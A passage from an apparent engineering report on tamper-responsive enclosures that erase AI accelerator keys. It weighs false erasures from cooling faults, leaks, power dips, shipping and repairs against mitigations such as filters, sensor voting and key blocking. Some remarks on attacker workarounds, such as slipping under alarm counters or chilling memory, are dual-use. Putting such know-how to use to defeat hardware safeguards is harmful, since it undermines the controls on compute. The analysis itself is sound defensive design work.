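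The inlet sensor has the largest margin partly because it barely responds to what happens at the chip. An attacker could heat one side of the enclosure without changing the sensor's reading. A board sensor would be a compromise, but its normal reading would depend on the workload, the coolant temperature and nearby components. A designer would have to measure that reading in a working rack before choosing a limit.

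### Failures that affect a whole building

A CDU often serves several racks, so a pump failure can heat them all at once. The paper on cooling allocation models six racks that share one CDU and its limited pump capacity. Six GB200 racks would contain 432 accelerators, and a shared failure could trigger all of their enclosures within a short time.

A failure of the building's cooling usually leaves more time, because the pipes contain a lot of water. About 820 kg of water can absorb a rack's 115 kW for five minutes while warming by 10 °C. Designers sometimes add a small storage tank or enlarge the pipes to hold more water, according to ASME, the American mechanical engineering society. But the water helps only if pumps keep moving it past the chips, and Vertiv writes that most liquid cooling systems have no dedicated backup power.

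*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports modeling by the engineering firm Cundall of a data center losing mains power. The chillers stop immediately, but servers on backup power keep producing heat. In one scenario with no stored water and no backup power for the cooling, temperatures exceeded industry thresholds within seconds. Backup power for the pumps and fan units slowed the rise, but water storage helped more.

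Cundall compared its model with a live test in October 2025, and the temperatures of water entering and leaving the storage tanks agreed within 0.2 °C. This supports the model's predictions for the water loop more strongly than those for individual chips. Wild also describes trouble restarting chillers in Sydney, where the returning water was so hot that it caused excessive pressure in the chillers, which could shut down again after a few minutes. An enclosure that survived the first overheating might then overheat again while staff believed the problem was over.

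CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, also had a cooling problem in one of its US zones on 20 November 2026. The problem affected computing, storage and networking, and CoreWeave turned off some of its computers to reduce the heat, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). Shutting computers down early could also keep enclosures below their temperature limits when a building's cooling fails gradually, but not when a pump stops and leaves only seconds to act.

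In June, chillers failed during record heat at a data center on the grounds of a hospital in Portsmouth, England, and the hospital had to move some appointments (ServerNews, *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте*, 2026). The hospital's equipment was not an AI cluster, but hot weather is a hazard for any data center that depends on chillers or outdoor radiators. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists cooling issues, software bugs and hardware limitations as the main causes of the year's major outages.

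Public reports of cooling failures rarely include temperatures inside the servers, so it is impossible to calculate how many of these failures would have triggered the tamper sensors in an enclosure with a particular temperature limit.

### How leaks start

Liquid cooling adds many places where coolant can leak. In Datacenter Dynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, a representative of the data center operator NTT points to the extra pipes, joints and moving parts, and the valves that people plug in and out. A GB200 rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, so it has 54 quick connectors if each tray has one inlet and one outlet. Measured leak rates for these racks are hard to find, but if each connector had, for example, a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, about 5% of racks would have at least one leak annually. A data center with 1,000 such racks would then have about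 one leak a week.

TweakTown reported that manufacturers had found leaks in early GB200 racks before mass production, and linked them to branch pipes, quick connectors and hoses from outside suppliers. It expected the fixes in time to avoid affecting shipments. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September* still referred to widespread reports of coolant leaks. That article may partly reflect the same early problems, so it does not prove that the fixes failed.

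A connector can leak because its seal has worn out, dirt keeps its valve from closing or a tray is slightly out of line. Poorly maintained coolant can also damage the loop from inside. Slime and particles can block the narrow channels in a cold plate, and corrosion can eventually make a hole. To prevent this, Lenovo requires clean water with fewer than 100 bacterial colonies per milliliter, a 50-micron filter and treatment against corrosion and microbes. Mainali lists acidity, electrical conductivity and particle count as signs of change in the coolant.

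The coolant in Nvidia's liquid-cooled network switches is normally at 2.4 bar, according to Nvidia's manual. At that pressure, a hole 0.2 mm wide would release roughly 25 milliliters a minute in a jet moving at about 20 meters a second. The jet could spray sideways or upward and wet parts of an enclosure far from any drip tray.

Some coolant spills don't involve the racks. In November 2026, between 5,000 and 6,000 gallons of propylene glycol (about 19,000 to 23,000 liters) spilled at a site in Southaven, Mississippi, that belongs to the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. WXXV's *MDEQ responds after chemical spill at xAI facility in Southaven* (2026) reported that the liquid reached a drainage ditch. It did not reach the nearby creek, according to Stephenson's *SpaceX Cleaning Up 5,000-Gallon Chemical Spill at Southaven Facility* (2026). Hackett's *Chemical Spill Reported at xAI Site in Southaven,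 MS* (2026) quotes a local news report that the liquid came from a tank, so the volume spilled doesn't indicate how much coolant could reach a tamper mesh.

### Leak sensors and automatic shutdown

A typical leak-sensing rope contains two separate conductors. Liquid bridges them and lets a current flow, and a spill can trigger a tamper mesh in the same way. The Open Compute Project's *Cold Plate Leak Detection and Intervention White Paper* lists automatic responses to a leak, such as cutting the power, closing valves and shutting down the CDU. Staff can reverse all of these, unlike a tamper response.

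Nvidia's instructions for the GB200 and GB300 scale the response to the size of the area at risk. The company's Mission Control software manages the computers, while the building management system controls circuit breakers and valves.

| Where the leak is | How the power goes off | What happens to the coolant |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | The tray's own controller starts a shutdown timer | It keeps flowing |
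| Switch tray | Mission Control turns off the tray | It keeps flowing |
| Rack | Mission Control or the building system cuts power to the rack | The building system closes the rack's supply and return valves |
| Row of racks | The building system cuts power to every rack in the row | The building system shuts down the row's CDU |

An enclosure could therefore lose power and cooling because of a leak elsewhere in the row. If the power goes off first, only leftover heat can warm the enclosure, and it will probably stay below its temperature limit. If a fault closes the valves while the rack is running, the enclosure starts to heat rapidly, as calculated above.

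Nvidia's plan for leak sensor faults, including false alarms, is to request an on-site inspection. This is sensible when the alarm can only turn off a computer. If an enclosure erased its device key on the same signal, the inspection would come too late to save the key and could only explain why it was lost.

A sample log in Nvidia's *Leak Detection* contains four alarms marked "large" between 27 December 2025 and 30 January 2026. They cleared after 37, 73, 101 and 108 seconds, and three came from the same tray. A real puddle would seldom disappear so quickly. The alarms may have been false readings, or they may have been tests, since another listing on the page includes trays in a category called "hwqa-gb200", which looks like an abbreviation for hardware quality assurance. If the sensors had controlled an erase circuit that ignored alarms shorter than one minute, three of the four alarms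 would still have erased the keys.

Lenovo's *Leakage problems* also warns that a small leak may escape both of a server's leak sensors, so somebody may have to look for it. A tamper mesh covers far more of the enclosure than a sensing rope does, so it could detect a small leak first and erase the keys before the leak sensor turns anything off.

### Coolant on a tamper mesh

Whether a drop of coolant shorts a mesh depends on its chemistry. Pure water is a poor conductor, and so is propylene glycol. The chemicals that protect the loop from corrosion are often salts, however, and they make the mixture conduct much better. The resistance of a film of liquid between two parallel conductors is

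*R* = *g* / (*σ* × *h* × *l*),

where *g* is the gap between the conductors, *σ* is the liquid's conductivity, *h* is the thickness of the film and *l* is the length of conductor that it covers.

A film of treated coolant 0.1 mm thick that covers 10 mm of conductors spaced 0.2 mm apart would have a resistance of about 2,000 ohms. This assumes a conductivity of 0.1 siemens per meter, which is plausible for this kind of liquid. The same film of very pure water, with a thousandth of that conductivity, would have a resistance of about 2 million ohms. In the Square patent's circuit for payment terminals, the coolant would trip even the low threshold of about 3,300 ohms, while the pure water would not trip a threshold of 1 million ohms. But the water would not stay pure for long, because it would dissolve dust and residue from the board.

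A continuous coating over the mesh would keep the liquid away from the conductors. Switches are harder to protect because their contacts have to move, and a guard ring makes them more sensitive to liquid by design. Coolant can also leave a conductive residue when it dries, so a switch might trip again after a technician fixes the leak.

Leaks could also affect enclosures without exposed conductors. Water has a much higher permittivity than air or plastic, so it strongly increases the capacitance between nearby electrodes. A puddle on a capacitive cover could therefore change its readings without touching a conductor. Water also absorbs and reflects radio waves, so a leak inside a case could disturb the system that Staat and colleagues tested. They did not test leaks or liquid cooling, and it is uncertain whether flowing coolant or air bubbles would add noise during normal operation.

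### Opening an enclosure to find a leak

Even a false leak alarm could lead to a real tamper event. Lenovo's *Coolant leak problems* requires staff to open the server's top cover to check the light on the leak sensor. If the light indicates a leak, they turn off the server, unplug its hoses from the manifold and slide it out. They then remove the front and rear covers and look for liquid around the hoses, on the system board and under the covers of the cold plates.

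In a tray-sized enclosure, the first of these steps could trigger a lid switch. The technician would have to either leave a possible leak inside or erase the keys of four accelerators to look for it.

Leaving the tray closed is not a lasting solution. Lenovo's server shuts down when it detects a leak and will not restart until someone resolves the problem. Lenovo's advice on unexpected shutdowns also mentions a damaged or pinched sensor cable, so a dry server might need the same inspection. If the cable were inside a sealed enclosure, a minor cable fault could keep the accelerators out of service until someone authorized to open it arrived. If the leak was real, coolant could continue to corrode the board during the wait.

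## Power disturbances, shipping and repair of AI racks

Even with perfect cooling, an enclosure would have to tolerate changes in supply voltage, transport by truck and regular repairs. A rack's power supplies should absorb most electrical disturbances before they reach a circuit board. Shipping and repair could cause more trouble because they can involve shaking, unplugging or opening the enclosure itself.

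### Why the load swings

Training a large model repeats a short cycle many times. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) describes this cycle using data from Microsoft's training clusters. Each GPU works through its share of the data and draws nearly its maximum rated power. The GPUs then exchange results, and their power draw can fall almost to idle. Because thousands of GPUs do this at the same time, the swings add up instead of averaging out, and a data center's demand can rise and fall by tens of megawatts.

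Most of the variation in their measurements was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, but individual changes can be much faster. According to Nvidia, a rack can go from about 30% of full power to 100% and back in milliseconds. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists a maximum of 130 kW per rack, so power would rise from about 39 kW to 130 kW. At 51 volts, the current would rise from about 760 to 2,550 amperes.

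The frequency stays roughly constant within a training run but varies between runs with model size and hardware layout, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). A filter tuned to one run may therefore work poorly for the next.

Equipment makers have begun to smooth these swings, mainly to protect the grid. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU and reduce peak grid demand by up to 30%. The swings continue inside the rack, and Nvidia designs the computers and wiring there to tolerate them.

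Another feature steadies the GPU's power consumption by making it burn power when its workload is light. This should also steady the voltage inside the rack, but it increased energy use by 10.5% in a simulation by Choukse and colleagues. The hardware also wears out. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle had a reason to stress this drawback, because it was explaining why it had written its own software alternative.

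### What a voltage sensor would register

The Open Compute Project publishes limits for rack power supplies. Nvidia's racks may use somewhat different limits, but the published figures give a good idea of the power that reaches a tray. *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification* (Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) sets the output at 51 V, falling to 50.5 V at full load. If the load jumps from 10% to 100%, the voltage may dip by another 1 V and must settle within 3 milliseconds. *Open Rack V3 Base Specification* (Charest, Mills and Vorreiter, 2022) requires trays on such a supply to work normally between 46 V and 52 V.

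When mains power fails, a fully loaded power supply can run for 20 milliseconds on stored energy. After 10 milliseconds, it lowers its output by 3 V, and the rack's backup battery takes over at about 48 V.

An IBM 4769 resets when its 5 V supply falls below 4.76 V, which is 4.8% under the nominal value. The same percentage drop on a 51 V supply would give a limit of about 48.5 V.

| Condition | Lowest voltage | Would a 48.5 V limit trip? |
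|---|---|---|
| Steady full load | 50.5 V | No |
| Load jumps from 10% to 100% | 49.5 V | No |
| Battery takes over at full load | 47.5 V | Yes |
| Load jumps while the battery is in use | 46.5 V, if the same 1 V dip applies | Yes |

An enclosure with this limit would keep running through normal training but reset whenever the battery took over. On a 4769, this reset would be a soft tamper, so the card would keep its secrets. High voltage is less of a concern because the supplies must never exceed 54 V, about 6% above nominal, and the card erases its secrets only at about 26% above nominal.

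Newer power supplies may reduce the problem. Advanced Energy makes a 5.5 kW model that sends the battery a separate signal while the power supply still has more than 5 milliseconds of energy left, which keeps the voltage to the trays close to 50 V.

A designer could instead put the sensor behind the tray's regulators, which convert the incoming voltage to the roughly 1 V that a chip uses. The regulators would then filter out most outside disturbances before they reached the sensor. But the sensor would be exposed to the chip's own sudden changes in load, and it would need tight limits to catch an attacker who causes very brief dips.

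Even a very low error rate could be too high. At one swing per second, a tray goes through about 31.5 million swings a year. If one in a billion looked like an attack, a data center with 1,000 racks of 18 trays would have about 570 false alarms a year. If each false alarm destroyed all four accelerators in a tray, the data center would lose about 3% of its accelerators a year, more than ten times the 0.25% that Petrie and Aarne's cost figures allow.

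A more serious failure is possible if the supplies reach their current limit. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, explain that computers draw nearly constant power, so their current is approximately

*i* = *P* / *v*,

where *P* is the power and *v* is the voltage. When the voltage drops, the computers draw more current, which can pull it down further. For a 130 kW rack, a drop from 51 V to 48 V adds about 160 amperes. Supplies with capacity to spare can provide this. If they are already at their limit, the voltage can collapse, and every tray in the rack loses power.

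### Grid faults and emergency shutdowns

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a power line in Northern Virginia out of service, and nearby data centers switched to backup power in two waves. Their combined load was about 3,800 megawatts, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, compared with roughly 1,500 megawatts in similar events in July 2024 and February 2025.

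The 2024 event is better documented. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review* that all of the lost load was data centers. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, the data center engineer Shalin Savalia says that the line faulted six times in 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time, and that the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

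Even the shortest of these dips was too long for an Open Rack power supply, which can carry a full load for only 20 milliseconds. The capacitors in a GB300 rack hold about 4,700 joules, enough to run 130 kW for 36 milliseconds at best. A rack therefore needs its own battery or a central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to get through such a dip. Savalia writes that computing continues without interruption when a transfer succeeds, so the loss of thousands of megawatts from the grid may have had no effect on a circuit board.

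Whether a voltage sensor detects a dip can depend on where the battery is. A central UPS can hide the dip completely, but some Open Racks contain their own batteries and need no central UPS (Dansie, De Kruijf and colleagues, 2020, *Colocation Facility Guidelines for Deployment of Open Racks*). In such a rack, the 2024 fault could have caused up to six drops of 3 V in 82 seconds, which might have triggered a tamper circuit that treats repeated dips as attempts to disrupt the processor.

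Protective equipment in data centers has already misfired in a similar way. According to Savalia, most of the load lost in 2024 disconnected at the third dip, because many sites counted the disturbances and typically switched to backup after three in a minute. They stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand.

Backup power can also run out. Song and colleagues list an incident in Dallas in May 2024 in which a generator tripped and the UPS ran until its batteries were empty. An enclosure's tamper battery would then be its only source of power. The same is true after an emergency shutdown for a coolant leak, although a rack with its own batteries may keep running until a controller turns those off too. Tamper detection therefore has to treat complete loss of power as normal, as it does in an HSM with a good battery.

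A low-voltage sensor must also ignore the slow rise in voltage when power returns, or it will trip every time the rack starts. An Open Rack supply takes about 60 milliseconds to rise from zero to 51 V, and after a short circuit it may try to restart five times at five-second intervals.

Grid regulators want data centers to stay connected during brief faults, and PJM expects mandatory requirements in 2027. Savalia warns that staying connected will let disturbances reach further into the building. It will also mean tests that raise and lower the supply voltage by 10% while the computers are running. Power supplies that meet the Open Rack specification should tolerate those tests, because they accept up to 305 V and a 277 V supply raised by 10% reaches 304.7 V.

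### Chips that wait for a building

Accelerators may arrive before the site can use them. Song and colleagues report that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work can take 5 to 10 years. The total lead time ranges from about 2 years in Mumbai to 10 in Tokyo, with Virginia at 7. Delivery times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, and some finished data centers cannot be connected to the grid.

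None of these figures measures how long chips sit in storage, and published waiting times for accelerators are hard to find. Few owners would willingly store chips for years, since newer ones would overtake them and the owners could send them to another site instead. It seems reasonable for designers to plan for a wait of 6 to 24 months.

An 18-month wait would use up half the guaranteed three-year life of a battery like those in Entrust's network HSMs. This is manageable if the battery is not used while the rack is running. A bigger problem is that nobody receives a low-battery warning from an unplugged rack in a crate. An owner with 1,000 racks might have 18,000 tray batteries of the same age, all running down at the same time.

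Some enclosures would need to be plugged in while the rack is stored in a warehouse. If each of a rack's 18 trays had a spinning mesh that used 10 watts, the rack would use about 1,600 kilowatt-hours a year, whereas capacitive covers would use no electricity.

Charest and colleagues allow long-term storage of an Open Rack between −40 °C and 50 °C and short-term storage between −20 °C and 65 °C. The IBM 4769's nominal lower limit before it erases its secrets is −38 °C, so a warehouse could get cold enough to trigger the enclosures while keeping the rack within its long-term storage specification.

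### What happens on the way to the site

AI racks usually travel assembled. Lenovo builds and tests each complete liquid-cooled GB300 rack at the factory so that the customer can install it directly. *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* (Jackes, 2026) lists the weight of a GB300 rack as 1.36 tonnes, so moving one takes a ramp or a forklift. HPE sells a crate ramp for Nvidia's rack design. An impact from rough handling affects all 72 accelerators in the rack.

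The limits for shock look very different from one product to another. A longer, gentler shock can be as severe as a short, sharp one, so it helps to compare the change in speed. For a pulse shaped like half a sine wave, this is

Δ*v* = 2*AT* / π,

where *A* is the peak acceleration and *T* is the duration. The table applies the formula to the Open Rack power supply and to an ordinary server from Dell, and assumes that Dell's pulses have this shape.

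| Equipment | Shock limit | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Rack power supply, switched off | 12 g for 11 milliseconds | 0.82 m/s |
| Open Rack power supply, running | 6 g for 11 milliseconds | 0.41 m/s |
| Dell server, in storage | 71 g for 2 milliseconds | 0.89 m/s |
| Dell server, running | 40 g for 2.3 milliseconds | 0.57 m/s |

The two limits for switched-off equipment differ by a factor of six in acceleration but by less than 10% in speed. Both correspond to a fall of about 4 cm onto a hard floor without a bounce, so packaging has to protect the equipment from higher drops. Keyhani and colleagues require a packaged power supply to survive a drop of 8 inches (20 cm). Limiting the deceleration to 12 g in that drop would take about 17 mm of cushioning.

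The duration of a shock can determine whether it triggers a tamper switch. The filter in the earlier payment terminal example ignores a contact that opens for less than 7 milliseconds. It would screen out a 2-millisecond shock, but an 11-millisecond shock could hold the contact open long enough to trigger the switch.

Published recordings of shock and vibration inside AI racks on trucks are hard to find, so it is unclear how often a real journey exceeds these limits. Laboratory simulation is the closest substitute. Vertiv put a packaged rack through a modified version of a standard truck-delivery test and found no damage or loose parts. But inspecting the rack afterward would not reveal whether a switch had opened for 11 milliseconds and closed again.

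A speaker at the OCP APAC Summit in August 2025 said that the Open Rack V3 ecosystem lacked robust protection for shipping loaded racks. The speaker was presenting a new packaging design, so they may have slightly overstated the problem.

The last few hundred meters of delivery also expose racks to shock and vibration. Charest and colleagues require a loaded rack to roll over a 4 mm step, cross a 25.4 mm gap, drop off a 19 mm edge and travel 800 meters on concrete. A rack falling straight down 19 mm lands at about 0.6 m/s, which is within the limits for switched-off equipment. Oracle tells customers to keep the delivery route free of raised-pattern flooring because it can cause vibration.

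A 12 g shock is unlikely to move a one-gram switch contact by itself, because a force of only about 0.1 newtons is enough to hold the contact in place. The lid is a bigger risk because the same shock pulls on a 2 kg lid with about 235 newtons. A thin lid may bow between its screws and release a tamper switch near the middle.

A mesh is more likely to be damaged by repeated bending. If a panel flexes 20 times a second during a two-day drive, it bends about 3.5 million times. A conductor might crack during the drive or, as in a payment terminal, fail only later.

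A coolant joint could also fail after delivery. If a tray shifts slightly against the manifold in transit, the seal may look sound until technicians fill the loop. The enclosure would arrive intact, then register a tamper event from the leak during installation, when shipping is no longer the obvious cause.

### Fans, pumps and motion sensors

After installation, vibration is much weaker but never stops. Dell allows up to 0.26 g for its running server, and the Open Rack specification requires testing a running power supply at 0.5 g. Both figures are limits, and measurements of vibration from the pumps and fans in AI racks are hard to find. At 0.26 g, the force on a 2 kg lid is about 5 newtons, so the main danger is loose screws.

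A motion sensor would have more difficulty distinguishing theft from normal vibration. A thief who carries a tray away carefully may accelerate it by less than 0.1 g, which is weaker than the vibration Dell allows. A threshold low enough to detect the theft could therefore trip in normal operation.

Measuring tilt works better, because averaging over a few seconds removes vibration but not gravity. But technicians also tilt racks. Dansie and colleagues treat a slope of 1 in 12, about 5 degrees, as the steepest practical one for a heavy rack, so the alarm would have to tolerate at least that much tilt during delivery.

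Among the continuous designs, fans already use up part of the tolerance of Staat and colleagues' radio system, while Götte and Scheuermann's spinning mesh has a margin of about 80 g, far above any vibration during operation. A 71 g shock during shipping would come close to that margin, but only for 2 milliseconds.

The nShield Connect avoids the problem because it does not respond to movement or vibration. Entrust relies instead on the unit's lid switches, seal and barriers behind the vents. The tamper circuit has its own clock and records when an event occurred, and Entrust gives different instructions for events in transit and events after installation. A similar clock in an AI enclosure could help an investigator match an alarm to a truck's route or a repair.

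### Repairs that disconnect or open a tray

Large training runs need frequent repairs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted hundreds of times, mostly because of hardware. A restart probably fixed some of these interruptions. If 200 had required opening a machine, a run of the same length on 100,000 GPUs would require 1,250 openings at the same rate per GPU.

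Operators have a strong incentive to make these repairs quickly. As *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explains, every training step waits for the slowest GPU, so one faulty component can slow the whole run. Unless the operator can switch to a spare, waiting two days for an inspector to open a tray could lose far more work than four accelerators would have done in that time.

Many tasks don't require opening anything. Technicians can replace an Open Rack power supply while the rack is running and update the supplies' software one at a time. But removing a tray always cuts its power, because the connector is designed to switch the tray off before it leaves the busbar. The table lists the permission each task might need if the owner is also the suspected attacker.

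| Task | Effect on a tray-sized enclosure | Suitable authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Replace or update a power supply | None, if the other supplies carry the load | Normal site access |
| Move a tray to another slot | Loses power and coolant but stays closed | A log entry and a check that the tray is back |
| Send a tray away for repair | As above, with the risks of shipping | Approval from an inspector before it leaves |
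| Replace a network card or drive inside | Opens the lid | Two people, one of whom does not work for the owner |
| Replace a hose or cold plate inside | Opens the lid and may expose the chip | An inspector present throughout |

The last two tasks are the hardest because the lid switch would correctly register them as openings, so better sensors would not help. The enclosure needs a way to allow authorized repairs, and an attacker would try to misuse it.

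### Events and accelerators exposed

The table below assumes one enclosure around each tray of a GB200 or GB300 rack. The second column gives the evidence and labels it as a measurement, an incident report or a specified limit. The other columns are inferences. The last column counts the accelerators that each event could affect, though most would probably survive most events.

| Event | Evidence | Sensor affected | Likely response | Accelerators exposed |
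|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training load swings | Measured: mostly 0.2 to 3 cycles per second | Supply voltage | None with suitable limits; otherwise a reset | Every one in the training run |
| Grid fault, with working backup | Measured: dips of 42 to 66 milliseconds | Supply voltage | None behind a central UPS; possible reset with rack batteries | All at the site |
| Grid fault, with exhausted backup | Reported: Dallas, 2024 | Battery monitor | None until the tamper battery runs low, then erasure | All at the site |
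| Long storage | Reported: finished buildings without a grid connection | Battery monitor; temperature | Erasure if the battery runs down or the warehouse gets too cold | Every stored rack of the same age; 1,152 in an order of 16 racks |
| Hard knock in transit | Specified: 12 g for 11 milliseconds | Lid switch; mesh | Erasure | 4 to 72 |
| Leak after a rough journey | No measurements found | Mesh; lid switch | Erasure when the loop is filled | 4 or more |
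| Vibration from pumps and fans | Specified: 0.26 g to 0.5 g | Motion sensor; loose lid switch | None without a motion sensor; otherwise occasional false alarms | 4 at a time |
| Removing a closed tray | Specified: power goes off before removal | Supply voltage; motion sensor | None if the tamper battery is good and there is no motion sensor | 4 |
| Opening a tray for repair | Measured: hundreds of interruptions in one run, not all needing repair | Lid switch | Erasure unless someone has authorized the repair | 4 |

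## Ways to make accidental erasure rarer or less costly

Most ways of making accidental erasure rarer also make some kind of attack easier. How much protection is worth giving up depends partly on how many accelerators an operator would otherwise lose and whether it would lose them one at a time or in groups.

### Scattered and clustered losses

Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure with a 0.1% chance of an accidental erasure per year. The operator loses 100 a year on average. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so 130 spares would be enough in nearly every year.

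If the same average came entirely from cooling faults that each disabled a whole rack of 72 accelerators, the operator would have about 1.4 such faults a year. One year in four would have none, but one in six would have at least three, disabling 216 accelerators or more. A fault in a CDU that serves six racks could disable 432 at once.

A supplier could truthfully quote 0.1% a year in both cases. Buyers would also need to know how much of the risk comes from shared causes, which affects how many spares they need and which remedies are worth paying for.

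| Remedy | Accidents it can prevent or soften | Accidents it does not help with | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time filter or alarm counter | Switch bounce, sensor noise, brief voltage dips | Overheating, leaks, flat batteries | Detection of attacks that are too short or too infrequent |
| Separate warning and erase limits | Moderate heat, cold or low battery voltage | A broken mesh, very fast heating | Little, if the erase circuit works up to the higher limit |
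| Agreement between sensors | A fault in one sensor | Events that affect every sensor | An attacker may need to defeat only one sensor |
| Blocking secrets before erasing them | Heat, cold and voltage alarms | A flat battery | The key stays in memory for longer |
| Replaceable or redundant batteries | Worn-out cells, long storage | Heat, leaks, knocks | Some access to the tamper circuit's power supply |
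| Transport mode | Knocks and delays in shipping | Accidents after installation | Protection against theft or alteration on the way |
| Authorized maintenance window | Planned openings of the lid | Unplanned events | Protection against whoever controls the authorization |

### Filters and counters

A simple filter requires several identical samples in a row before it signals tampering. STMicroelectronics' *TAMP Exported Functions*, which documents the tamper inputs of one of the company's microcontrollers, lists settings of two, four and eight samples. If the chip samples a lid switch 100 times a second, an 11-millisecond shock covers at most two samples, so it could trip the two-sample setting but not the four-sample one. Even eight samples take only about 70 milliseconds. Nobody could open a lid and reach a key in that time, so the filter barely weakens protection.

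Voltage sensors are harder to filter because an attacker's spike can be as short as an accidental one. Silicon Labs' *AN1247* (2025), a manual for another family of microcontrollers, warns that spike detectors sometimes give false alarms and should not usually trigger a severe response directly. The chip can count alarms and respond only when the count reaches a limit within a set period. In one example, the limit is 32 alarms in about one second, so an attacker could make 31 attempts in that time, or about 2.7 million a day, without triggering the response.

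A limit of four alarms in 33 seconds, another example in the manual, would cut that to about 7,900. Even if a poor detector misfired at random once an hour, four misfires would fall within the same 33-second period about once in 3,600 years. Across 100,000 units, that is about 27 false responses a year.

This estimate fails if one event causes several alarms. On the Silicon Labs chips, all the sensors assigned to the filter share one counter, so a disturbance that triggers three sensors adds three to the count. The chips also store their tamper settings permanently, including this limit, so an operator who later finds them too sensitive cannot relax them.

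### Limits that turn off the heat

IBM's 4769 card resets at a temperature 7 °C below the one at which it erases its secrets. If the card heated at 1.1 °C a second, the rate estimated for a GB200 rack without coolant flow, it would erase them about six seconds after resetting.

The lower limit should automatically cut power to the accelerator, the source of the heat, because six seconds is too short to repair a pump. Resetting only the enclosure's security circuit would leave the accelerator running at up to 1,200 watts.

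A designer could widen the gap by lowering the first limit, which would cause more shutdowns, or by raising the second, which would require tests to show that the erase circuit still works at the higher temperature. Sensor quality also matters. Silicon Labs describes its built-in temperature sensor as "not completely accurate" and generally suitable only for systems that stay well within their temperature range.

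### Requiring two sensors to agree

Suppose each of two sensors has a 0.001 chance of tripping falsely in a year, and the device erases its key only after both have tripped. If the trips are independent, the chance of a false erasure in a year is one in a million. A fleet of 100,000 devices would average one false erasure every ten years, compared with 100 a year if each device had one sensor and erased its key when that sensor tripped.

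Sensors in the same enclosure often share causes, however. If a fraction *β* of each sensor's false trips comes from events that trip both, the chance becomes

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²,

where *p* is the chance that one sensor trips. With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The result is about one in ten thousand, or ten false erasures a year across the fleet. This is ten times better than using one sensor but 100 times worse than the estimate for independent trips. A third sensor exposed to the same events would barely help, because the first term would stay the same.

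Sensors therefore work better in combination if they respond to the same attack but have different causes of false alarms. A tamper mesh and a light sensor are a better pair than two temperature sensors on one board, since drilling can affect both the mesh and the light sensor, but leaking coolant would normally affect only the mesh. However, an attacker could drill in the dark, and the light sensor would then not confirm the alarm.

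Petrie and Aarne suggest sensors that can each trigger the response independently, which would catch more attacks than requiring sensors to agree but cause more false erasures. If each of two sensors detects 95% of attacks, and their misses are independent, a device that responds to either one detects 99.75% of attacks, compared with about 90% for a device that requires both. With three such sensors, a rule that any two must agree would detect about 99.3%, and disabling one sensor would not defeat it. Events that trip all three would still cause false erasures.

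### Blocking a key without erasing it

Some microcontrollers can lock their secrets after an alarm without erasing them. In what STMicroelectronics calls "potential" mode, the chip blocks reading and writing of the secrets until software clears the event. In "confirmed" mode, it erases them automatically.

STMicroelectronics' *Tamper configuration* describes the same two modes for most of the company's larger processors, whose tamper inputs include temperature and backup voltage. A designer could set a temperature alarm to lock the key and a broken mesh to erase it. Designers need to check each chip, though, because the STM32MP15x line always erases secrets, and "potential" mode on the other lines locks only some of them.

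Digi says that one of its embedded computer modules can either block or erase secrets, including a "root hardware unique key". This suggests that blocking could work for an accelerator's device key, although none of these chips was built to control an accelerator.

A blocking circuit can also trigger accidentally. According to NXP's *Limitations in accessing privileged SNVS registers in HAB CLOSED mode*, the security state of some NXP chips determines whether they may use their stored secrets. NXP's *i.MX Security* describes a timer on one chip that software must turn off within about a second of a reset. Otherwise, the chip registers a security violation and enters a "soft fail" state. A slow start-up program could therefore stop every unit that runs it from using its keys.

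The main weakness of blocking is that it leaves the key in memory. An attacker who has set off a temperature alarm could keep chilling the memory until its contents would survive a loss of power, or try to drill in and probe it. Blocking is reasonable only while the mesh is intact and the erase circuit still works, so a broken mesh or a temperature near the circuit's limits should cause immediate erasure.

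Blocking also requires a rule for when to unlock the key, which STMicroelectronics leaves to the product's designer because it cannot provide a generic procedure. If an accelerator's owner could clear the tamper event with ordinary software, blocking would offer little protection against that owner. The chip would have to require a signed message from an inspector before unlocking the key.

A timer can limit how long the key stays in memory. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes an open-source security chip that responds to alarms in up to four stages. A designer could use these stages to interrupt the software, reduce its privileges, wipe secrets and reset the chip. Software can stop the sequence unless the designer has locked that option.

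In OpenTitan's example, the four stages last 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million clock cycles. If the clock runs at 100 MHz, they take about 11 milliseconds in total. The counter has 32 bits, so at that speed each stage can last at most 43 seconds, and all four together less than three minutes. That maximum is enough time for a computer to check whether the coolant has stopped flowing, but not for a person to visit the rack.

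### Batteries and transport

Petrie and Aarne allow the tamper battery to be inside or outside the enclosure. Technicians can replace an outside battery without opening the enclosure. An attacker can also reach it, but disconnecting it just erases the key, as long as the erase circuit acts before the voltage drops too far. The device also needs an upper voltage limit so that an attacker cannot damage the erase circuit through the battery leads.

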